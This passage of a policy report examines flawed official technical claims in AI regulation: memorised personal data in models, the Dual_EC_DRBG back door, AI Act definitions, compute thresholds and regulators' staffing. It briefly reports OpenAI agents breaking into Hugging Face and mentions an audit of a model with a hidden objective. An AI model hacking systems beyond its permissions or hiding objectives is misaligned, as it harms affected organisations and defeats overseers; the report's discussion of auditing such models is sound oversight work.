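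Neither ruling is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists OpenAI's appeal as pending before Munich's higher court, and Getty took its case to the English Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. In July 2026 the same Munich chamber ruled against the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung* (2026), the presiding judge said copyright couldn't vanish between training and a recognisable output. Suno said the ruling misrepresented its technology and that the company might appeal.

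The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the question soon. Two of the four questions in *Like Company*, a Hungarian case before the court about Google's Gemini chatbot, concern training. In November 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that it declare those two inadmissible, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles (CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). His opinion does discuss the trained model itself, but under the heading "the hypothetical part" (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

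Even a final ruling on copyright wouldn't decide the data protection question, because a model can reproduce a song that contains no personal data, or reveal someone's date of birth without copying a sentence.

### Hamburg's best defence

The Hamburg authority presented its paper as a contribution to a debate, based on what it knew at the time. Its strongest argument concerned the effort needed to extract personal data. The test under the GDPR is which means people are reasonably likely to use, not whether a research team could extract someone's data given enough time and money. For most people whose names appear in the training data, asking the model a plain question will produce nothing accurate. Vischer rejects Hamburg's technical reasoning but agrees that in many uses, perhaps most, a model contains no personal data in the legal sense. According to Vischer, whether it does depends on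 who is asking. A company that uses a model to sort invoices has no reason to ask it about Donald Trump, while the provider of a public chatbot has to expect that users will.

The Court of Justice has since given this approach some support. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, it held that data with names replaced by codes can be personal data for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. Treating every model as personal data would also be awkward, because anyone who downloaded one would take on legal duties towards strangers without knowing that their details were in it.

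Deleting information from a model is also hard. Nolte and colleagues, who think some models are personal data, tried to change what a small model, GPT-J 6B, had learned about who was president of the United States. The edited model gave the new answer when asked directly, but still gave the old one when asked a related question. A filter on a chatbot's output can stop a false statement about someone much sooner, but it doesn't help once other people have downloaded the weights and run them without the filter.

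Hamburg's argument about effort was only a fallback. Its main argument was that the weights contain no information relating to individuals, so the means of extracting such information are irrelevant. That factual claim about the weights is wrong for passages and facts that a model has memorised. It also fits poorly with the authority's own advice, since the paper tells companies to guard against the extraction of personal data from models.

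Measurements of memorisation cannot answer the legal questions of how much effort is reasonable, whether illegal attacks count, and who is responsible for a downloaded model. Hamburg could have defended much of its advice by writing that most models hold retrievable data about relatively few people. Companies would then have had to check whether their own model was an exception.

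## Official definitions, thresholds and standards that failed technically

The Hamburg authority's paper was not binding, but governments also write technical claims into standards, laws and official guidelines. Errors in these are harder to undo because companies build products around them.

### A random-number generator with a possible back door

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess. A computer makes them with an algorithm that expands a short random seed into a long stream of numbers. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys and read the messages. In June 2006 NIST, which sets encryption standards for civilian US government computers, recommended four such algorithms. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, whose work includes breaking other countries' codes.

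Dual_EC_DRBG uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives another point, sP. A computer can calculate sP quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from P and sP to s. The algorithm keeps a secret number s and uses two fixed points, P and Q, specified in the standard. At each step it calculates sQ and outputs most of that point's horizontal coordinate. It then calculates sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

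Whoever chose the two points could have started with Q, picked a private number d, and set P equal to dQ. That person could then take an output, recover the point sQ, and multiply it by d. The result is sP, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. In the version with the smallest curve, the output omits 16 of the coordinate's 256 bits, so recovering sQ requires trying about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

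Cryptographers saw the possible back door while the standard was still a draft. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes minutes in which NIST staff say that members of an industry committee working on a parallel standard raised this problem and a slight bias in the output. According to the minutes, removing the bias would also have made the back door impractical. For example, leaving out half the bits would have given an attacker 2^128 possibilities to try.

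NIST instead added a method for generating other points, but it still recommended the originals, and a product had to include them to pass NIST's validation programme. The staff said they did not change more because they thought a back door was unlikely and the Defense Department was already using the algorithm. They later concluded that they should have asked whether a standard should include an algorithm that could have a back door, rather than whether this one did.

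NIST's own specialists had concentrated on the generators they knew best, which use a different branch of cryptography. Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014) reports that the reviewers blamed a lack of expertise in some areas and too much trust in the NSA. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible back door at a cryptography conference. They couldn't show that anyone held the number d, and NIST left the standard in place for another six years.

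In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened an encryption standard, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST cryptographer John Kelsey (2014) recalled in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* that NIST then told everyone to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, an algorithm in the standard, and reopened the standard for public comment. NIST removed the algorithm in April 2014.

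By then more than 50 validated cryptographic modules included Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST pointed out that this didn't mean security products used it widely, but some versions of a popular software library from the company RSA used it by default. Withdrawal didn't remove it from products already in use. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that someone had replaced the point Q in the firewalls' version of the algorithm in 2012. Whoever chose the new point could probably decrypt some customers' traffic.

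The visiting committee advised NIST to hire more technical staff with cryptographic expertise, use more outside experts, and hold open competitions for new standards where appropriate. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, but the committee said NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST's acting director, Willie May, agreed that the agency "must strengthen its in-house cryptography capabilities", according to Lincoln Daily News (2014).

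Other people had already found the flaw and told NIST about it. More cryptographers would probably have helped NIST judge how serious it was and insist on the simple repair. They would also have needed enough standing to overrule a more expert agency and a powerful customer.

The reviewers had a related worry about 15 elliptic curves that the NSA generated for digital signatures. NIST confirmed that the constants for the pseudorandom curves came from starting values put through a one-way function, which makes it hard to design a curve with a chosen weakness. But NIST couldn't tell how many starting values the NSA had tried. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could have tried a few million values and kept one that produced a weak curve. No one has found a class of weak curves large enough to make this practical. Edward Felten, one of the reviewers,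 still wanted NIST to choose new curves in public.

### "Free of errors"

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, set a standard that no developer could meet. Article 10 required the data used to train and test high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

Large datasets contain errors, including the ones researchers use as a reference. A month before the draft appeared, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. For ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled pictures, their estimate was at least 6%, or about 3,000 of the 50,000 pictures in its validation set. Some items have no agreed correct label. Two radiologists may disagree about whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour,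 and a dataset that records either opinion contains an error according to the other radiologist.

No authority could have confirmed compliance either. If it checked 3,000 random labels from a set of a million and found no mistakes, the set could still contain up to about 1,000 mistakes by the 3/n rule. Any company that an authority examined closely enough would have been in breach, so the authority could have chosen which companies to punish.

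Correct data doesn't guarantee a fair or accurate model. A model trained on past hiring decisions can copy an employer's prejudice even if every entry is correct. Some useful methods, such as differential privacy, add noise on purpose.

Companies and researchers objected during the consultation, and lawmakers changed the text before anyone had to comply with it. The final Act, from June 2024, requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and "to the best extent possible" free of errors and complete in view of the system's purpose. An introductory paragraph adds that this requirement should not prevent the use of privacy-preserving techniques.

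Companies can meet the new wording, but an authority now has to judge how much effort was possible. It could ask a company to have independent specialists relabel a random sample and report the error rate for each group of people the system affects, which would at least give the authority and the company a measured figure to discuss.

### What counts as an AI system

The AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system. The main requirement is that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Read literally, this could include a trend line in a sales spreadsheet. The Act's introduction therefore says the definition should not cover simpler traditional software, and the Commission published guidelines in February 2025 to explain the difference.

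The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude four kinds of software from the definition: systems for improving mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding approximate solutions), and simple prediction systems. Many of the examples are sensible. A database that lists last month's customers isn't AI, and neither is a forecast that uses last week's average temperature as its prediction for tomorrow.

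The guidelines mention logistic regression as an example of a well-established optimisation method, but it is a way of making predictions. A welfare agency could use it to estimate the chance that an applicant qualifies for a benefit. The software multiplies facts such as income and household size by weights, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability. It chooses the weights by fitting them to thousands of past cases. This is machine learning on a small scale, and it matches the guidelines' own description of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. The guidelines also give a spam filter trained on labelled emails as an example of an AI system, and a programmer could build that filter with logistic regression.

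A day after the guidelines came out, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, objected to them in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The ICCL read the exclusion as covering regression only when the software uses it to speed up an optimisation, and argued that the law still covers a regression that helps decide who gets public assistance. This is the better reading, because the guidelines distinguish improving a system's computing performance from adjusting its "decision making models". But a company that wants to avoid the Act could easily read the exclusion more broadly.

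ICCL also criticised the guidelines' reasoning. The Commission treats many years of settled use as one sign that a system is only basic data processing. Age is a poor test, because neural networks are old too. Researchers built the first ones in the 1950s, when statisticians were already using logistic regression, and banks were using neural networks to read cheques in the 1990s.

Another exclusion covers every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. Taken literally, this exclusion would exempt a hiring program with a billion weights from the law if the program predicted no better than a simple average. The Commission's examples, such as a shop's forecast of daily sales, suggest that it didn't intend this.

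The guidelines are also unclear about older, rule-based AI. They list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something an AI system, but exclude a chess program that works by searching through possible moves.

The law firm blog Data Protection Report's *The Commission’s guidelines on AI systems* (2025) also found no obvious logic in the examples, though it expected companies to welcome the passage on regression. The case for drawing a line somewhere is reasonable. Banks and insurers have used simple statistical formulas for decades, often under supervision, and most are far easier to inspect than a neural network. If they all counted as AI systems, companies would spend a lot of time working out which duties applied, and regulators would have less time for the systems they understand least.

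But the Act's duties depend mainly on what people use a system for, so most AI systems have none, as the guidelines acknowledge. A broad definition would therefore put little burden on a shop that forecasts its sales. A narrow one could exempt a benefits formula that affects thousands of people because the formula is simple, even though its simplicity does not help the people it refuses.

The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025 without changing the disputed passages. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the law. A company that relies on the exclusion could find out years later that the law covered its system all along.

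### Counting operations

A numerical definition seems to avoid such arguments. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26, according to the National Law Review.

Outsiders usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

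Parameters are, for this purpose, the model's weights. For each token of training text, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

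That is more than three times the EU's threshold and about a third of California's, so the model would have extra duties in the EU but none under California's frontier-model rules.

The formula's accuracy depends on the parameter and token counts, and many companies publish neither. If an outsider's guess at each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the estimate for this model could be anywhere from 9 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds, to 1.4 × 10^26, which is above both.

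The estimate also depends on the model's design. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Someone unaware of this design who used all 671 billion weights would get 6 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold.

A second method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the training time. With 16,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second and reach 40% of that in practice, the example model would take about 65 days to train. An agency that has the company's records can calculate the figure both ways and ask about any large difference.

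### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He said public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, and he attributed most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms.

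LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, and worried about international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply pointed out that the statement covers most, but not all, of the year's models, so Anthropic's largest may still have used more than 10^26.

SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a model only if the model is above the law's compute threshold. Some of the most capable models on sale in 2026 may therefore have been exempt, although a developer with even one model above the threshold counts as a "frontier developer". An agency that relied on public estimates of training compute would have thought the law covered models that it didn't, and could have lost in court when the company produced its records.

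Outsiders have also underestimated how much computation models use. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the 10^26 threshold as several orders of magnitude above current models, but it is less than three times the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta had reported in 2024 for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

Anthropic's statement is a company's own claim, and a developer has a reason to report a low figure if that reduces its duties. To check it, an agency would need the training logs and the chip-hours, ideally with bills from a cloud provider that has no stake in the answer. The European Commission can request such records from a developer, but California would generally have to open an investigation first.

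### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it applies before anyone has tested the model. Before starting a training run, a company knows roughly how many operations the run will take, so it can prepare, and a regulator can find out in advance which companies to watch.

The threshold also spares small developers. On the assumptions above, at $2 an hour per chip, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million and one of 10^25 about $14 million. Universities and most start-ups can't spend that much on one model. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, praises California's thresholds for their "clear and narrow scope", but accepts that the definition of a frontier model could be better.

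Compute is a much weaker measure of danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold even though the American testing centre had found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models. The threshold also misses increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only about 10^25 in a little over two years.

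Training compute also excludes the work a model does in use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that no model it tested could take over its simulated company network until the model had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Processing that many tokens takes a 400-billion-parameter model roughly 2.4 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the compute in the training example.

A compute threshold can still work as a filter despite such errors if someone can correct them. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, a provider above it can argue that its model isn't one, and the Commission can change the threshold itself. California's process is slower. From 2027 its Department of Technology must report each year on whether the definitions need updating, but it can only recommend changes. In November 2026 the state recommended baseline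 standards for all AI companies and independent testing, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If the legislature adopted these recommendations, less would depend on the compute threshold.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set their own limits using pretraining loss instead of compute. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would commit not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But Kaplan notes that it leaves out the second stage of training, where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A regulator would also need the company's help to measure loss, whereas it could partly check compute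 from a cloud provider's records.

### How the errors came to light

| Text | Who exposed the problem | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 | Cryptographers on a standards committee, then outside researchers, then a leak | NIST withdrew it in 2014 |
| "Free of errors", 2021 | People who commented on the draft | Lawmakers changed it before it applied |
| AI system guidelines, February 2025 | A campaign group and lawyers, after publication | The Commission kept the wording in July 2025 |
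| California's 10^26 line, 2025 | Policy researchers, then a company's disclosure | Annual reviews begin in 2027 |

Public comment took the least effort of these routes, and it worked best on the AI Act, where the people who could change the draft had no stake in the exact words. Comments on Dual_EC_DRBG were just as accurate and came just as early, but NIST had a reason to keep the algorithm and too few people who could judge the objection. The leak changed NIST's view of how likely the back door was and made inaction embarrassing. It revealed nothing new about the mathematics, which Shumow and Ferguson had explained six years earlier.

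Outside researchers can find faults in material they can read. Anyone could examine the constants in the encryption standard, Free Press could examine the filings behind the FCC's broadband figures, and ICCL needed only the text of the guidelines. Researchers could also predict that efficient models would fall below a compute threshold, but they couldn't tell which models already had, because the developers kept their compute figures secret.

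California also learned about a gap in its reporting rules from a company. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Without the disclosure, officials might not have known about the incident.

Voluntary disclosure exposes some errors more readily than others. Anthropic chose when to publish information about its compute and in how much detail, and it was not harmed by revealing that its models had used less than outsiders thought. A developer whose models had used far more than the public estimates would have had less reason to correct those estimates.

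## Surveys and counts of regulators' staff, pay and budgets

An agency needs staff to check the training logs a company hands over or to examine its model. Staff and money are the easiest parts of an agency's capacity to count, and arguments about AI regulation often rely on these counts. Press reports sometimes confuse current staff with posts an agency hopes to fill, so it helps to compare their figures with job advertisements and official pages.

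### People and money

On 28 July 2026, five days before the European Commission gained its powers over AI companies, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Two days later, in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) gave slightly different numbers from a Commission official: 38 people in the AI safety unit, 34 in the regulation and compliance unit, and 145 in the whole office. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit employed over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds.

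*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the EU was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. According to Soares, however, the Commission had only proposed those 38 posts, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), supports her account. It invited people to express interest in about 40 contract posts during 2027 and reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment. The posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technologists, so filling them all would not give the Commission 40 model testers.

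The office also fell behind earlier hiring plans. In early 2024 the Commission expected it to need about 100 staff, 80 of them from outside, without extra money from the EU's long-term budget, Euronews (2024) reported. That May the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people when it began work in June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). But in autumn 2025 the office had just over 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In November it wanted 53 more, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (2025). In July 2026 it had 145 people, roughly the number the Commission had announced two years before.

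Critics want a much larger team. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). Nobody can check these targets against experience yet, because the Commission hasn't announced any evaluations under its new powers.

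National authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act. Each of the 27 member states had until 2 August 2025 to name its authorities and a single point of contact. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The think tank interface counted designated authorities instead, and found that in early 2026 nine states had officially designated theirs and ten more were in the process. Most of these 19 countries divide the work among existing regulators, 14 in one case, while Poland is creating a new one. A country with 14 authorities may need to find machine learning expertise for each of them, because being named doesn't provide an authority with engineers.

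In September 2026 New York's governor announced the first full-time hire at the state's new AI oversight office, deputy director Marc Gilman. He is a technology lawyer and the former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Companies had to start registering with the office in November. Once enforcement begins in January, large developers will send it quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, and it will need someone with technical training to read them.

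The American testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. This fits the British institute's own figure. AISI lists £66 million per financial year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. It also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion and can arrange over £15 million in research grants. The American centre can get help from other federal laboratories, so the two budgets don't include everything each can use. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer, and ten people paid $1 million each would use up the American centre's whole budget.

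### Ways to hire experts, and what they cost

The EU's AI Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, with little tax. That is good pay in most fields but a small fraction of what a leading AI company pays. Transformer found other obstacles to recruitment. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept another job while they wait. The Commission employs only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance their nationalities.

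The UK government exempted its AI Security Institute from many of these constraints. The institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. The institute has also reported over 100 technical staff on its website. At least two people left the EU's AI Office for the institute in 2025.

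This freedom has let the institute recruit from the companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Such people know where a developer is likely to have cut corners, but they may also be inclined to trust former colleagues, and some may own shares in a former employer. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* praises the institute for hiring, within three months, people with over 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies. That is a modest total, equivalent to about ten people with five years each.

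The EU's new staff contracts last one year at first, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total. An investigation under the AI Act can last up to ten years, so everyone who opened a case could have left before it ends.

Secondments, in which an agency borrows people from other employers, are faster but even shorter. von Knebel mentions a Canadian scheme that aims to bring 50 outside specialists into the public service, and a Singaporean one that also sends officials to work in companies. American agencies can borrow university researchers for up to two years, and then for two more, while the university remains their employer. When these people return to their employers, they take most of what they have learned with them. Borrowing from a university instead of a company reduces the conflict of interest but may not remove it, because industry also funds academic research. An agency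 can impose a cooling-off period before former staff take industry jobs, but this will deter some good candidates from applying.

Several teams can also share one group of specialists. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville gives technical help to the Commission officials who oversee large online platforms. In late 2024 it had 35 full-time staff, according to FedScoop's *Europe’s fight for AI transparency faces staff and pacing challenges*, and it too struggled to compete with private salaries. Clara Helming of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch said its staff seemed to be former academics, and that its published papers didn't draw on its privileged access to platforms. She thought it was useful to have the former academics in the same building as the people supporting investigations. Sharing means each team doesn't have to hire its own experts, but when several investigations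 need the same statistician, some have to wait.

For general-purpose models, the Commission can also consult the scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to an evaluation. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of 60 independent experts for two-year terms. Their subjects include evaluation methods and how to decide which models pose systemic risk. If each expert gave the panel 20 days a year, together they would do the work of five to six full-time employees. Many will also have other jobs, and research contacts with AI companies that the Commission has to track.

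Applications to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems, two days before enforcement began in August 2026. His field is very relevant, but the post was empty for most of the time the office was preparing to test models.

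### Asking regulators whether they are ready

Mhairi Aitken, David Leslie and colleagues interviewed people at British regulators of different sizes and remits for *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a 2022 report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They found skills shortages and large differences in readiness, and proposed a common hub where regulators could pool knowledge and expertise. Interviews can help identify what regulators struggle with, but they can't establish what share of agencies could check a company's claim. In 2024 the British government announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills, and a parliamentary committee called the sum clearly insufficient.

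The more recent *State of SupTech Report 2025*, by the Cambridge SupTech Lab and Digital Transformation Solutions, covers only financial supervisors, 148 of them around the world. S&P Global's *Closing the gap* reports that 54% said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models, and 56% said they had limited capacity to supervise new technology. Financial supervisors have checked banks' risk models since the 1990s, so they may be better prepared than most regulators.

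The 148 supervisors are probably not a random sample, since those interested in technology are more likely to answer such a survey. Even if they were, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points. The larger problem is that the supervisors were judging themselves. A supervisor that wants a bigger budget has a reason to admit weakness, and one that has never tried to test a model may not realise how hard it is. A better survey would give every agency the same flawed model report and count the flaws each one found.

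### Do future jobs make regulators lenient?

Close contact with industry could also lead to regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and colleagues, reports interviews about this risk with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers pay attention to, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts mostly feared that this influence would lead to weak regulation or none. The interviews help identify how capture might work, but 17 experts' impressions can't establish how often it happens or whether it changed a particular decision.

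The evidence is better on one route, the "revolving door" between agencies and industry. An official who hopes for a job with a company might treat it gently. Or they might be tough to show their skill, since companies and their lawyers pay well for people who know how an agency builds a case.

In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues tested both ideas at the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. They judged how aggressive the lawyers had been by outcomes such as the damages collected and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. On the whole, lawyers who later left for private law firms had been more aggressive, though there was some sign of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

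David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi reached a similar conclusion about bank regulators in *The revolving door and worker flows in banking regulation* (2014). Using public CVs, they found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks were rewarding lenient officials with jobs. The researchers think it more likely that banks hire people who understand complicated rules, which may give regulators a reason to keep the rules complicated. They also found that regulators, especially better educated ones, were leaving sooner than in the past. The revolving door can therefore leave an agency with less experienced staff even if it doesn't soften enforcement.

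These results may not carry over well to AI. The SEC study covers only cases that the agency brought, so it would miss a lawyer who favoured a future employer by never opening a case. The lawyers could also choose among many firms that defend companies against the SEC, and those firms value lawyers who have been tough opponents. An AI evaluator's most likely private employers are the handful of developers whose models the evaluator tests.

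Patent examiners are a closer comparison, because they decide on applications from firms that may later employ them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later work in industry become more supportive of it in their last year in office. Together, the studies suggest that the risk depends on what behaviour impresses the next employer.

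Senior politicians move to AI companies too. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. ACOBA, the committee that advised former ministers on new jobs, agreed in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made many decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors. This isn't evidence that he made any of those decisions to please a future employer.

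### What the Madoff examiners missed

Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, paid old clients with new clients' money while claiming to earn steady returns by trading shares and options. The scheme collapsed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general investigated why the agency hadn't caught him, and published *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* in August 2009.

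From 1992, the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff and carried out three examinations and two investigations. One complaint came from Harry Markopolos, who had worked with options. A few hours of calculation convinced him that Madoff's returns were impossible, and he pointed out that the whole options market was too small for the trades Madoff claimed to make. Most of the staff who handled the complaints lacked that background. A member of one examination team told the inspector general that the team's experience was in general litigation, not in trading shares and options.

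Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission caught Madoff in contradictions, but they accepted his explanations and never confirmed his trades with an independent source. Shares bought in the United States normally leave a record at a central depository. In early 2005, a single fund that invested with Madoff supposedly held about $2.5 billion of large American companies' shares through him, but his account at the depository held less than $20 million worth. Examiners in the 1992 inquiry looked at depository records, but they got those records from Madoff.

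An examiner can ask the depository for its records without understanding options, but expertise would have made the examiners suspicious enough to ask and confident enough to doubt a famous financier's answers. An AI examiner who has never trained a model is in a similar position. A company's statement that it removed all test questions from its training data may sound routine, and the examiner may not know which file would show it to be false.

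The inspector general found no evidence that anyone on these examinations or investigations had a financial or other improper connection to Madoff that influenced the work. The case is therefore a better example of missing expertise than the Boeing 737 MAX, where lobbying and a lack of understanding are hard to separate. The SEC had about 3,500 staff, so the failure wasn't simply due to a shortage of people. At one point its Washington and New York offices were both examining Madoff, and neither knew about the other's examination until he told one of them.

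### Headcount and the ability to check a claim

Other agencies' records show the same weak link between staff numbers and results. About 65 examiners assigned to JPMorgan missed the London Whale's growing position, while the British centre that found so many faults in Huawei's code had only 38 staff. The EU's AI safety unit had the same number in July 2026, but the British centre examined one company's products and had the source code, while the AI Office has more than 30 companies to question.

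A large staff also can't test a model it can't get access to. In 2026 the British institute, which had about six times as many people as the EU's safety unit, did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The EU has a legal right to access but few people to use it. Doubling the staff might therefore help the EU unit a lot, but it would do little for the British institute when a company won't provide a model.

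Headcount does matter below some minimum. One person, however talented, can't read every developer's risk assessments, investigate incidents and repeat safety tests. If only one employee understands how to check a training log, the regulator loses that ability when the employee resigns.

An agency could measure its ability to find faults more directly by testing its staff on models with known faults. Anthropic did something similar when it gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. An agency could ask a university to prepare 20 models, plant a fault in ten of them, and then count how many faults its staff found and how many sound models they wrongly flagged. The result would be rough, since a team that found eight of the ten faults could have a true success rate from about 44% to 97%. It would also cover only the kinds of fault that the university planted.
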